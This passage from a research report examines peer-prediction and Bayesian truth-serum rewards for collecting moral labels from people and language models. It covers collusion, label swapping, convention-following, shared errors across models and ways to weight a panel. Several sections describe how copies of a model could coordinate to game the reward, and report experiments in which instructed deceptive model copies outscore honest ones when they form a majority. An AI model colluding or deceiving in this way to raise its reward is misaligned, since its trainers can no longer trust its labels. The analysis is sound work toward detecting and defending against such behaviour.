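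| Questions | Ordinary summary correct | Only claims most pages support | Pages chosen by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google queries with answers from Wikipedia | 25% | 39% | 72% |
| Questions on news, drugs, records and other topics | 16% | 38% | 77% |

The improvement is large, but the test's design favoured the method. For each question, Jiang and colleagues generated four reliable pages by paraphrasing one correct reference answer, so those pages were bound to agree. They also generated a very brief correct page and two unreliable ones. On a moral question, pages may agree closely because they come from the same church or campaign, and they would score just as highly.

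### The missing test on moral labels

A limited search found no study that set out to train a model on moral labels with these rewards, or to score its moral labels with them. The closest is a second experiment by Mytsyk and colleagues, in which a user keeps pressing the model over five turns. One of its three parts uses questions built around stereotypes, and the researchers always counted "false" as the right answer because it rejects the stereotype. All five models they trained held their positions for longer on average across the three parts, and three of the improvements were statistically significant. But a model that answered "false" to everything would get a perfect score on the stereotype questions.

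*Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) studies moral labels, but without a peer-prediction reward. It compares three leading language models with nearly 700 human annotators on more than 100,000 texts. Skorski and Landowska modelled the disagreement between annotators instead of treating the majority's label as correct. The language models typically ranked among the top quarter of annotators and missed far fewer moral elements than people did. The comparison measures how well a model recognises moral content in a text, which is a different skill from judging whether a lie is wrong.

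A team that tried the truth serum on a model's moral verdicts would also have to change the prediction question. Mytsyk and colleagues ask the model what percentage of people would answer "true", but they score the prediction against the model's own 64 responses. The two percentages may be close enough for facts, but they could be far apart on moral questions. Suppose a model judges the lie to the dying patient wrong in 70% of its responses but expects only 43% of people to agree. "Wrong" then has an information score of +0.49 and "not wrong" has −0.64, so training would make an undecided model more certain merely because it differs from the public. The prediction score would gradually push the stated percentage towards 70%, where both answers would score zero, but the model's verdicts might have shifted a long way by then.

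## Coordination and collusion among reporters

A truthful equilibrium deters a single liar, but not several reporters who change their answers together. The methods that compare many cases pay nothing when everyone gives the same answer in every case, but a group can coordinate in other ways that pay as well as honest reporting, or better.

### Swapping the labels

If all the raters swap their answers in a batch of cases like the dying patient's, reporting "wrong" when they mean "not wrong" and the reverse, they agree with one another exactly as often as before, so each still earns 8 cents. A rater who went back to reporting sincerely while the others kept swapping would match them 34% of the time on the same case and 42% across cases, so she would lose 8 cents.

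Kong and Schoenebeck proved that, without information about the prior, no truthful method can guarantee that honest raters earn more than raters who all swap "wrong" and "not wrong" in their reports. Two mirror-image populations show why. In the first, 30% of honest verdicts are "wrong", and in the second, 70% are. If everyone in the first population swaps, their reports are identical to honest reports from the second, so the method must pay both groups the same. The same holds in reverse. A method that always paid honest raters more than swappers would therefore have to pay honest raters in the first population both more and less than honest raters in the second, which is impossible.

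The team can tell the two situations apart with a little outside knowledge. Knowing which answer is more common may be enough, as Feng, Yu and Chen (2022) note in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*. The team could also slip in a case of someone torturing a dog for fun and check whether the reporters call it "not wrong".

Reporters are also unlikely to drift into swapping. If every rater swaps at random a quarter of the time, the payment falls from 8 cents to 2, and if they swap half the time it falls to zero. It recovers only when they swap most of the time. Mytsyk and colleagues argue that an ordinary instruction-tuned language model starts near sincerity and would have to pass through lower rewards to reach full swapping. A model that was already deceptive could start past the lowest point, though, where more swapping increases the reward.

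### When everyone follows the conventional answer

A more realistic danger is that reporters could agree on a signal that is easy to read off a case, without judging the case itself. For moral questions, the obvious signal is the conventional answer, the one people usually give about cases of that kind.

Suppose the considered answers, meaning those that careful thought would lead to, are "wrong" for half the cases in a batch and "not wrong" for the other half. Each case also has a conventional answer, which matches the considered one 80% of the time. A reporter can judge the case herself, in which case she reaches the considered answer 80% of the time, or she can try to report the conventional answer, which she gets right 95% of the time. Reporters make these mistakes independently. Because the labels are balanced, Dasgupta and Ghosh's method pays, on average, the agreement rate minus one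 half, in dollars.

Two reporters who judge the cases agree on 68% of them (0.8² + 0.2²), and two who follow the convention agree on 90.5% (0.95² + 0.05²). A reporter who judges and one who follows the convention agree on 66.2%.

| | Her peers judge | Her peers follow convention |
|---|---|---|
| She judges | 18 cents | 16.2 cents |
| She follows convention | 16.2 cents | 40.5 cents |

Judging is an equilibrium, but when all her peers judge, a reporter earns only 1.8 cents more per case by judging than by following the convention. If the extra effort of judging a case is worth more than 1.8 cents to her, judging is no longer an equilibrium. Even if judging takes no effort, she does better to follow the convention if she thinks more than about 7% of her peers are following it. When all of them follow it, she earns 24 cents less per case by judging.

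A follower's labels are only slightly worse than a judge's, matching the considered answer 77% of the time rather than 80%. The difference is larger when the team takes a majority vote. Judges go wrong on different cases, so the majority view of a large group of them is nearly always the considered answer. Followers all tend to go wrong on the fifth of cases where the convention is mistaken, so their majority vote stays at 80% however many the team hires. The team presumably wanted careful judgment most in the cases where the convention is mistaken.

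Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that payment design can't remove this problem if the method must work for any group of three or more reporters without knowledge of how their information is distributed. Such a method uses only the reports, so it can't distinguish agreement that comes from judgment from agreement that comes from convention. The proof takes any two signals that the method can collect and supposes that the one the team wants pays less. Even if the two pay the same, reporters are better off with the one that takes less effort. For every method of this type, then, there is some situation in which all the reporters would prefer to use the low-effort signal.

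The theorem doesn't show how common such situations are. Careful judgment is still the better strategy if it happens to pay enough extra to cover the effort, which Gao and colleagues describe as luck. Their later summary, *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2020), gives a reason to expect that it won't. In its main example, students grade one another's essays, and superficial features such as length and spelling produce more agreement between students than careful reading does. A large class might not settle on one feature, but students who combined several would reach similar estimates. Moral conventions seem even easier to coordinate on, since everybody already knows them.

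Gao and colleagues cite several experiments in which people reported truthfully under peer prediction and one, from 2014, in which they colluded on uninformative answers.

The Bayesian truth serum rewards followers less, because it compares answers with predictions about the same case. If everyone can read the convention perfectly, everyone also predicts it perfectly, and the information score is zero. With the figures above and a very large group, followers average 0.115 on the information score and judges 0.126, so judges score slightly higher, before accounting for the effort of judging. But if reporters read the convention correctly 90% of the time instead of 95%, followers average 0.146 and outscore judges, so the team would be relying on luck here too.

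### Checking some of the answers

Gao and colleagues propose obtaining trusted answers for some cases, as when teaching assistants grade a sample of the essays. The team could keep peer prediction and compare reporters with a trusted answer on a random share of cases. Or it could drop peer prediction, pay reporters for matching the trusted answer on the checked cases, and pay a flat amount for the rest.

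Gao and colleagues proved that the first option needs at least as many checks as the second whenever, ignoring effort and checks, following the low-effort signal would be an equilibrium that pays everyone more than honesty does. One would expect it to need fewer, since it also uses the information in the other reports. Under natural conditions, their result held for every peer-prediction method they examined that fits their definition.

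In the running example, the difference is very large. Suppose a trusted panel always gives the considered answer, the team pays for matching it on the same scale as before, and judging costs one cent more than following. On a checked case, a judge expects 30 cents and a follower 27. With flat pay for unchecked cases, judging is worthwhile if the share of checked cases, p, satisfies

3p ≥ 1

so the team has to check a third of them. If it uses peer prediction for the unchecked cases, followers earn 22.5 cents more than judges on each of those. For judging to be the better-paid equilibrium, p must satisfy

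3p − 1 ≥ 22.5 (1 − p)

and the team has to check about 92% of the cases. Peer prediction works against the checks because it keeps paying people to follow the convention.

Flat pay also removes the reason to collude, because no reporter's payment depends on what the others do. Gao and colleagues say that a grading system of this kind worked well in a large class over three years.

Checking a third of several thousand moral labels would still be a lot of work. Paying ten times as much for a match would reduce the share to about one in thirty. The team could get the same reduction without raising the payment by choosing the checked cases well. If the convention is right on only half of them, a reporter who follows it matches 50% of the trusted answers, while one who judges each case still matches 80%. The team would first have to find enough cases where the convention fails, but it could then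 reuse them with many reporters, as long as reporters didn't learn which cases were being checked.

### Who could supply trusted moral answers?

Gao and colleagues argue that trusted answers are almost always available at a price, which is plausible for essays and restaurants. Their theory also requires that these answers be unbiased and that careful judgment match them better than the low-effort signal does, by enough to justify the extra effort. These requirements are hard to meet for moral cases.

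The team could use cases that hardly anyone disputes, such as cruelty for fun, to expose reporters who swap labels or answer at random. But these cases wouldn't expose a reporter who repeats the conventional answer without thinking for herself, because that answer is right in all of them.

A panel of ethicists could judge harder cases, but people disagree about whether ethicists are reliable or biased. A small group from the same population as the raters is more promising, if it has enough time and money to read each case closely, hear arguments on both sides and discuss it. Its answers would be a fair sample of considered opinion, which may be all the team wants, though considered opinion can still be mistaken. If the group simply follows convention, its answers are useless as checks.

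The team could also ask a factual question about each case, such as whether the patient had asked to be told the prognosis. That would identify raters who didn't read the case, but not those who read it and still gave the conventional answer.

A small number of trusted answers might keep more reporters honest in a design by de Alfaro and colleagues, which Gao and colleagues describe. Reporters form a tree. The team pays those at the top for matching trusted answers and those below by peer prediction. Reporters near the top have a reason to be honest, which gives the next layer a reason, and so on down. In the running example, a reporter whose peers all judge earns 1.8 cents more by judging than by following, so the tree could work with an effort cost of one cent. Each reporter has to know which layer she is in and trust that the reporters above her are judging.

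### Copies of one model

Human raters who work separately can coordinate only if they contact one another or happen to choose the same convention. Copies of a language model have the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so if each copy reads the same prompt and predicts the others' answers, they will probably all reach the same conclusion without communicating. They would also tend to interpret a convention the same way. If they always did, their agreement would rise from 90.5% to 100%, and the payment for following the convention would rise from 40.5 cents to 50.

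Shared weights also undermine the equilibrium argument, which depends on whether one reporter would gain by switching while the others carry on as before. In training, an update that makes one copy more inclined to follow the convention has the same effect on every copy.

How much this matters depends on what the training compares. In Mytsyk and colleagues' method, each update favours the responses that did best given what the others were doing. Suppose a team trained a model this way with the payments in the table above. If 5% of the model's responses followed the convention and the rest judged the case, judging would earn slightly more (17.9 cents against 17.4), and following would disappear. If 10% followed it, following would earn more (18.6 cents against 17.8). The update would then make following more common in every copy of the model, which would raise the reward for following at the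 next step. A group of people could shift the same way, but only as fast as its members individually changed their minds.

A team that compares whole versions of a model has even less protection. If it trains several versions and keeps the one with the highest average score, it will keep a version that follows the convention and averages 40.5 cents over one that judges and averages 18, even though judging is an equilibrium.

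Copies of a single model do have the advantage that their responses automatically share a prior, as Mytsyk and colleagues point out. Human raters probably don't share one on moral questions.

### Learning from past payments

Reporters might also coordinate by repeating whatever has paid well. Feng and colleagues studied this mathematically for two reporters who give each case in a long series one of two labels. The reporters are paid by Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, with the deduction made for matching the peer's label on the previous case. Before each case, a reporter chooses one of four strategies: report sincerely, report the opposite label, give the first label regardless of the case, or give the second regardless of the case.

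Economists often assume that learners have no regret, meaning that in the long run they earn on average at least as much as any single strategy would have earned them. The first result from Feng and colleagues is that, for any payment rule that uses a fixed number of past cases, two no-regret learners can fail to settle on sincere reporting. In the proof, both learners fix their whole sequence of answers in advance, without regard to the cases.

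Their second result concerns a narrower family of learners, who choose among strategies only by what each would have earned so far. If the reporters' signals are positively correlated, then with probability 1 such learners end up both sincere or both swapping. The running total for giving the same answer every time stays between −1 and 1, because a peer's label that earns the reporter a dollar on one case costs her a dollar on the next. The totals for sincerity and swapping are exact opposites, so one of them is always at least zero, and giving the same answer every time can't get more than a dollar ahead of it. If one reporter leans towards sincerity and the other towards swapping, both lose money until one of them changes. Once both lean the same way, each makes the other's choice more profitable.

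A revision of the paper corrects the version published in 2022 by adding the condition that a reporter's chance of trying another strategy must shrink quickly enough as the leading strategy's advantage grows. The paper's simulations don't confirm the theorem, because the simulated signals did not meet its assumptions.

A bigger limitation for moral labels is that none of the four strategies is to follow a convention, and adding one that does could change the outcome. If half of a reporter's peers follow the convention and half judge for themselves, she earns 28 cents by following it and 17 by judging. The process that pulls Feng and colleagues' learners towards sincerity would then pull these reporters towards the convention, without any of them having to suggest it to the others. This is an extrapolation from the theory, and no published experiment seems to have tested whether language models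 drift towards a convention in this way under peer prediction.

### When most of the reporters deceive

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover a reporter who deceives alone, but not a group that colludes. In a first test of groups, they used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B and instructed one, two or three of them to deceive.

The results depended on the scorer. With the 7-billion-parameter Mistral as scorer, a single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones, but when two or three of the four copies were deceptive, the deceptive copies scored higher. With SmolLM-360M, a much smaller scorer, the honest copies scored higher when one or two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were.

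The researchers also calculated what a copy would have scored if it alone had switched between honesty and deception. With the small scorer, honesty scored higher overall in all three mixtures, so a copy surrounded by deceivers would usually have gained by becoming honest. This is more encouraging than the comparison between copies because it suggests that training would tend to break up a deceptive majority.

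Qiu and colleagues tested whether the scores only measure how closely an answer resembles the majority's. They used an honest and a deceptive version of each of three models, so that neither side had a majority. The method still became better at exposing deception as the scorer became smaller relative to the reporters.

However, each of these deceivers followed its own instruction to deceive, so they weren't really colluding, and an answer of several hundred words can be incorrect in many ways. When the only choices are "wrong" and "not wrong", each liar has only one lie available, so two liars agree whenever their real views do. If we use the 8 cents from the dying-patient batch and average each reporter's payment over her three peers, the larger side earns more under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment.

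| Deceptive reporters out of four | Average pay of an honest reporter | Average pay of a deceptive reporter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.7 cents | −8 cents |
| 2 | −2.7 cents | −2.7 cents |
| 3 | −8 cents | +2.7 cents |

If three of the four reporters deceive, the honest one would gain by joining them, and none of the deceivers would gain by reporting honestly. A team that collects short moral labels should probably treat the Mistral result as a warning and ask for reasons as well as verdicts.

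### A rule for the whole group

Under the truth serum, no other equilibrium earns a higher average information score than sincerity. Mytsyk and colleagues prove the same for any rule that all reporters adopt for turning private signals into answers, such as "if your signal is 'wrong', say so only half the time", whether or not it is an equilibrium, provided that each reporter predicts the resulting answers as well as possible. A rule that sometimes gives the same answer for two different signals earns strictly less, and unanimity still earns zero.

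The theorem has several limits. Reporters who all swap the labels still earn as much as sincere ones. The result holds for very large groups, and the researchers treat their own groups of 64 as an approximation, without a guarantee. All the responses must also use the same rule, which suits samples from one model with one prompt but excludes a group in which copies with different prompts play different parts. The theorem covers only different ways of reporting one signal, so it doesn't apply to a group that stops judging the case and reads the convention instead. In the earlier example with 90% accuracy, that group earned 0.146, while the group that judged the case earned 0.126.

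Training can still lead a model to unanimity, even though unanimity scores zero. Suppose 90% of a model's responses call the lie to the dying patient "not wrong", but the predicted share is only 70%. "Not wrong" then has an information score of +0.25 and "wrong" has −1.10, so training pushes the model further towards "not wrong". Once every response gives that answer and predicts it with certainty, all the scores are equal and training stops changing the model. Two of Mytsyk and colleagues' training runs collapsed in this way, including the one that used the information score alone.

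## Shared error among models

Models can learn the same mistake from the same text without coordinating, and no score that uses only their reports can reveal this. Suppose ten models all label the lie to the dying patient "not wrong", and each predicts that 95% of the others will agree. The models may have recognised that the lie isn't wrong, or it may be wrong and they may all have absorbed the same excuse for it. The reports are identical either way, so any rule that uses only the reports gives the same verdict and the same rewards in both cases, and the verdict is mistaken in one of them.

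*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that if language models' errors are correlated, no rule that relies only on the models' own signals can reliably tell a unanimous correct answer from a unanimous wrong one. Asking the models how confident they are doesn't help, because their confidence is another report that shared training may have shaped. The theorem behind the surprisingly popular rule avoids the problem only by assuming that people's errors are independent once the truth is fixed, an assumption that can't be confirmed from the reports.

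Agreement among models can still be good evidence, but its strength depends on how often the models share errors, which researchers can measure only on questions with known answers.

### How correlation shrinks a panel

Suppose a team averages the judgments of n models that are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The average is then as reliable as the average of this many independent models:

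n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Suppose, for illustration, that the errors of any two models have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5. Ten such models are equivalent to 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. Adding more models hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here. With a correlation of 0.1, ten models would be equivalent to about 5.3 independent ones.

Shared error affects votes in a similar way. Suppose each of the ten models labels 80% of cases correctly. On half the cases they all give the same shared answer, which is right 80% of the time, and on the other half they judge independently. This also produces a correlation of 0.5. When all ten agree, they are wrong about 18% of the time. If they always judged independently, a unanimous verdict would be wrong about once in a million. A team that wrongly assumed the models were independent would be far too confident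 in their unanimous labels.

### Measurements on questions with known answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counts how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both answered incorrectly. This excludes agreement that comes from both models being right.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice among wrong answers |
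|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, the regression implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same answer to about 74% of the questions that both got wrong. For some pairs, the share was close to 100%. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of such questions, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

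A random-choice baseline underestimates how often independent reporters would pick the same wrong option, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Still, a tempting wrong option harms a vote equally, whatever the reason for its appeal.

The study's third dataset is closer to moral judgment. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers measured the difference between each rating and a human's. These differences had a correlation of about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. Part of this correlation must come from the human ratings, since an unusual human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

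Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help.

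That seems too strong for a team without an answer key, because it wouldn't know which model was best. The 15 models averaged about 75%, and the vote beat 11 of them, so voting was much better than picking a model at random. The researchers also note that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which they take to mean that the group "knows" nearly every answer. But if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. With only two moral labels available, some model will nearly always have the right one, which doesn't show whether any of them understood the case.

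### Testing the crowd rules on models

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether better ways of counting votes could overcome shared errors. They used five open models from three families, with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters, and four sets of questions with two possible answers:

- 35 expert-level questions from a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam
- 100 factual questions from BoolQ
- 100 questions from Com2Sense about whether a described situation makes sense
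- 100 questions about events that happened after the models' training data ended

Each model answered every question 25 times at each of two settings of temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. The researchers also asked each model for its confidence and for the percentage of language models it expected to answer "yes". They then combined the answers by five rules: a majority vote, the single most confident answer, a vote weighted by confidence, a vote weighted by predicted popularity, and the surprisingly popular rule. They applied each rule to each model's own answers and to a pool of 125 votes from all five models.

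No rule consistently did better than taking a single answer. On future events, every rule did about as well as chance. The surprisingly popular rule made little difference. The results for the largest model, Qwen3-235B, are typical, though the margins of error on the two voting columns are around 10 percentage points or more.

| Questions | Average single answer correct | Majority correct | Surprisingly popular rule correct |
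|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 21% | 20% | 25% |
| BoolQ | 70% | 70% | 72% |
| Com2Sense | 76% | 77% | 75% |
| Future events | 52% | 52% | 52% |

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues rarely found the informed minority that the surprisingly popular rule depends on. Models predicted other models' votes well but were much worse at judging whether an answer was correct. When everyone predicts the vote accurately, the gap between an answer's actual and predicted vote shares is small, and its direction may not indicate which answer is correct.

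On Humanity's Last Exam, the direction was usually wrong. The researchers reversed the rule, choosing the answer that was less popular than predicted, and got 80% right. They offer this only as a diagnostic, since the reversed rule did no better than chance on the other questions. Even as a diagnostic, it needs care. The majority answers of the five models were right on only 9% to 29% of these questions, so reversing an ordinary majority vote would have produced roughly 71% to 91%. The 80% probably reflects how misleading the questions were for these models more than anything about surprise. (In an appendix, the researchers write that the rule brought large gains on this benchmark, which contradicts their main text and their results for individual models.)

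Raising the temperature did not make the answers independent. It changed the most common answer in only 2.9% of cases. In a separate test on mathematics problems, when several models failed the same problem, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

Models can agree even on questions that have no correct answer. The researchers generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and asked models to choose A, B, C or D for each one. Some pairs of models agreed well beyond chance, with a kappa as high as 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa already accounts for any overall tendency to choose one letter, so the models must have been responding to the same features of the strings, perhaps a stray capital B.

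Peer prediction would reward this agreement. If two such models used the four letters equally often, Dasgupta and Ghosh's method would pay each of them about 26 cents per random string, compared with 8 cents for an honest judgment in the dying-patient batch. The subtraction doesn't cancel this payment, because the models agree more often on the same string than on different ones.

The paper's 2026 ICML version, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, suggests that agreement may still be useful as a warning that a question needs extra checking. Stronger models than those in the experiment are now available, and they make fewer mistakes. But if the pattern that Kim and colleagues found continues, these models will share more of the mistakes that remain.

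### An inverse rule that beats the majority

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports success with a rule called inverse surprising popularity. The team does not ask models for predictions, but records their answers to many questions and calculates how often each model gives a particular answer when another model gives the same answer or a different one. Despite its name, the rule does not choose the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer.

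Suppose two models are always right and two guess at random. The team doesn't know this, but it can see from its records that the first two always agree, while every other pair agrees half the time. On a new case, the first two answer "wrong" and the other two "not wrong", so the vote is tied.

The surprisingly popular rule uses the records to predict 2.33 votes for "wrong". The prediction is this high because each of the first two models' answers predicts the other's. The actual count is 2, fewer than predicted, so the rule selects "not wrong". The inverse rule uses the number of votes for "wrong" that the records would have predicted if every model had given the opposite answer, which is 1.67. The actual count is higher, so the inverse rule selects "wrong", which is correct. In effect, the inverse rule gives more weight to models that regularly agree with each other.

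Ai and colleagues prove that if every model does at least as well as chance and the models' errors are independent, the correct answer's average margin is largest under the inverse rule, followed by a majority vote and then the surprisingly popular rule, with ties possible. They tested the inverse rule on four models from different families. They also tested a weighted vote, which uses the records to estimate each model's accuracy.

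| Task | Majority vote | Inverse rule | Weighted vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two responses is preferred | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Who will leave a maternal health phone programme | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The gains are small but consistent. The inverse rule beat the majority about 96% of the time across all the combinations of models tested.

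Ai and colleagues' results are compatible with the failure that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues reported. Both teams found reasons to doubt the original surprisingly popular rule for language models. Ai and colleagues compared their rule with a majority vote on tasks where the majority was usually right, and they learned how the models relate from a large set of questions. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues used the models' own predictions, and got their most striking result on questions where the majority was nearly always wrong. When Ai and colleagues looked only at exam questions on which at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong option, every method was usually wrong. The majority was right 17% of the time, the inverse rule 19% and the weighted vote 25%.

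Suppose that the first two of the four models in the example are not always right, but are copies of a single model that guesses. They still always agree, and every other pair still agrees half the time, so the team's records look the same as before. The inverse rule still follows the copies' answers, but is now right only half the time. Ai and colleagues extend their theory beyond independent errors, but no extension could separate these two cases using the answers alone. For moral labels, the team would have to decide whether two models that always agree both judge well or had similar training.

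### How alike are models' moral labels?

Several recent studies measured how often models or people agree on moral questions. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* reports the human and model figures for ethics benchmark items, *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports those for moral scenarios, and *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports the figure for everyday dilemmas. All the statistics correct for chance agreement in a similar way to kappa.

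| Who gave the labels | Cases | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | Ethics benchmark items | 0.76 |
| Frontier models | The same benchmark items | 0.82 |
| Five frontier models | 100 moral scenarios | 0.78 to 0.79 |
| Three human annotators | 100 everyday dilemmas | 0.32 to 0.36 |

Only the two benchmark rows are directly comparable, and there the models agreed with one another slightly more than people did (91% against 88% before correcting for chance). The five models' 0.78 and the three people's 0.32 come from different cases, and everyday dilemmas are probably much harder to agree on. The 0.78 is also an average over easy and hard scenarios, and the models' agreement differed sharply between the two. Letting the models reason before they answered made almost no difference to their overall agreement.

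*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) posed 18 dilemmas to ten frontier models more than a million times in all, varying the wording and settings, and found that the models ranked the dilemmas in broadly the same order.

Agreement among models doesn't prove that they share errors, since they would also agree if they were all right. Researchers can't count moral errors without an answer key, but they can look for contradictions. *OMIT the Action* (2026) does this for omission bias, a preference for doing nothing. It presents each dilemma in two forms and counts a model as biased if it answers "no" to both, which separates a dislike of acting from a view about the outcome. All eight models tested had the bias, some much more than others. If a panel of these models agreed that a doctor should not intervene, part of the agreement could come from a shared tendency to answer "no".

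Models may also share a tendency to favour whoever narrates a dilemma. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Cheng and colleagues about disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. When given opposing framings of the same dispute, models affirmed conflicting moral perspectives in nearly half the cases. If every model on the panel reads the doctor's account of the lie, they may all excuse the doctor, and the team would mistake this for a consensus about lying.

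Comparing models with people can reveal other shared tendencies. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that models matched people's moral ratings on 30 well-known scenarios, but matched them less well when small wording changes altered the meaning. People rated campaigning for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners as much less moral than campaigning for wrongfully convicted ones, whereas models rated the two about equally. A panel of these models would have been nearly unanimous and very likely wrong. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), which studies the recognition of moralising language rather than the judgment of actions, also found that models relied heavily on surface cues, while people recognised subtler cases.

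The models' values may lean the same way too. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with a representative sample of US adults and found that most gave more weight to values associated with liberals and less to those associated with conservatives. More capable models differed more from the public. These results are preliminary because they come from a small sample of questions and responses. Differing from the average American is not a moral error, but a panel of models with similar values could be unanimous on a question that divides the public.

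### Training a model on its own majority answer

A team without an answer key could ask a model each question many times, treat the most common answer as correct and train the model to give it. How well this works depends on how often the most common answer is right.

Suppose 80% of a model's responses to each moral case give the same label, and that label is correct on 70% of the cases. A single response is then correct 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). If training makes the model always give its majority answer, accuracy rises to 70% but no higher, because the model now gives the wrong label every time on the other 30% of cases. Before training, a fifth of its responses to those cases were correct, and a later method might have found them.

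If the majority label is correct on only 30% of the cases, the same training lowers accuracy from 38% to 30%. In both situations, agreement between two responses rises from 68% to 100%, so the team could not tell from the labels whether the model had improved. Real training could do better or worse, since what a model learns from one case affects its answers to others.

Ding's (2026) audit, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, suggests that high self-agreement can be misleading. Fifty-three participants from a graduate computer science course asked models the same difficult science and mathematics questions 50 times each. On the science questions, an average of 89% of GPT-4.1's responses gave its most common answer, compared with 82% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. Yet GPT-4.1's most common answer was correct only 48% of the time, compared with 52% for the smaller model. Even when at least 80%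 of GPT-4.1's responses agreed, the majority answer was wrong on 48% of the questions. Ding did not train models on these answers, but if he had, nearly half of the training targets would have been wrong.

Ding notes that further training after a model has learned from text can make it repeat one answer more often without making that answer more accurate, though he doesn't identify the cause in this case. Shuffling the options also showed that some of the agreement came from a preference for certain positions. Mytsyk and colleagues' results are consistent with Ding's point about training, since training a model on the information score alone made its answers more uniform but less accurate.

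### Choosing models that fail differently

A more varied panel could reduce shared error, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that choosing models from several companies is not enough. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better way to choose them. They collected responses from 38 models to open-ended prompts and measured how much smaller a file-compression program could make two models' responses by compressing them together rather than separately. Two texts with similar patterns compress well together, even if their meanings differ. They adjusted for how often each character appeared, so that the measure depended on the order of the characters.

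They then checked how often each pair of models made the same mistakes on ten unrelated benchmarks. Shared failure, scored so that zero is the level expected by chance, averaged 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 among the least similar. Differences in meaning were almost unrelated to shared failure, with averages of 0.141 and 0.139. The team could use this method to choose models without a moral answer key. But the link was modest, and even the least similar pairs shared more failures than expected by chance. Nobody has tested whether the link holds for moral mistakes.

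Variety among models does not necessarily correct a shared error. *Differences in the Moral Foundations* found that companies' models weight moral values differently, but if most of them lean the same way, averaging their answers removes the differences and keeps the shared bias. Changing the language of the prompt is another source of variety, and *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) measured how often models give different verdicts on the same scenario in different languages. But asking in Hindi may change a model's answer without adding the judgment of anyone in India. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) found that models gave a homogenised picture of the world's moral values, and that multilingual models were not convincingly better at capturing the differences.

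### Adding people to the panel

Adding a person to a panel could help more than adding more models. The illustrative panel of ten models is worth 1.8 independent models, and adding any number of similar models could never raise that above 2. Adding one person who was as accurate as a single model, but made independent mistakes, could raise it to 2.8. The team would have to give her about 35% of the weight to get the full benefit, because with only one vote in eleven she would raise it to about 2.2.

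A human judge's mistakes won't be fully independent of the models' mistakes, because the models learned from what people wrote. She could easily notice that freeing rightfully convicted prisoners is different from freeing innocent ones, but she is less likely to notice a prejudice that she and the models picked up from the same culture. Judges from different traditions and generations would help more than several from one university, as long as they don't ask a model for the answer.

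If a human rater is paid by peer prediction and her peers are models, she earns more by predicting a mistake the models share than by pointing it out. Comparing people only with other people would remove that incentive, although the prevailing human norm could still distort their answers.

### Discounting models that move together

The team could also give less weight to models that tend to make the same mistakes. With two possible answers and independent errors, Ai and colleagues prove that the best weight for a model that is right with probability x is proportional to

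ln[x ÷ (1 − x)]

A model that is right 90% of the time then has a weight of 2.20 and one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, so one model of the first kind can outvote five of the second. But the team doesn't know x for moral questions. Ai and colleagues estimate it from how the models' answers relate, which gives more weight to models that agree with the others. If the agreement comes from a shared bias, the team should give those models less weight.

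The team can use information from outside the moral labels to decide how much weight to give each model. Five versions of one company's model should probably share a single vote, regardless of their labels. The team could also measure which models make the same mistakes on factual questions and give those groups less weight on moral ones, though models that share mistakes about chemistry may not share mistakes about lying.

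When the whole panel agrees on a case, the team could repeat the consistency test with a different narrator, or reword the question so that the same verdict requires a "yes" instead of a "no". If the panel reverses its verdict while the facts stay the same, at least one of its unanimous answers was wrong, and the team has found a shared error without knowing which answer was right.
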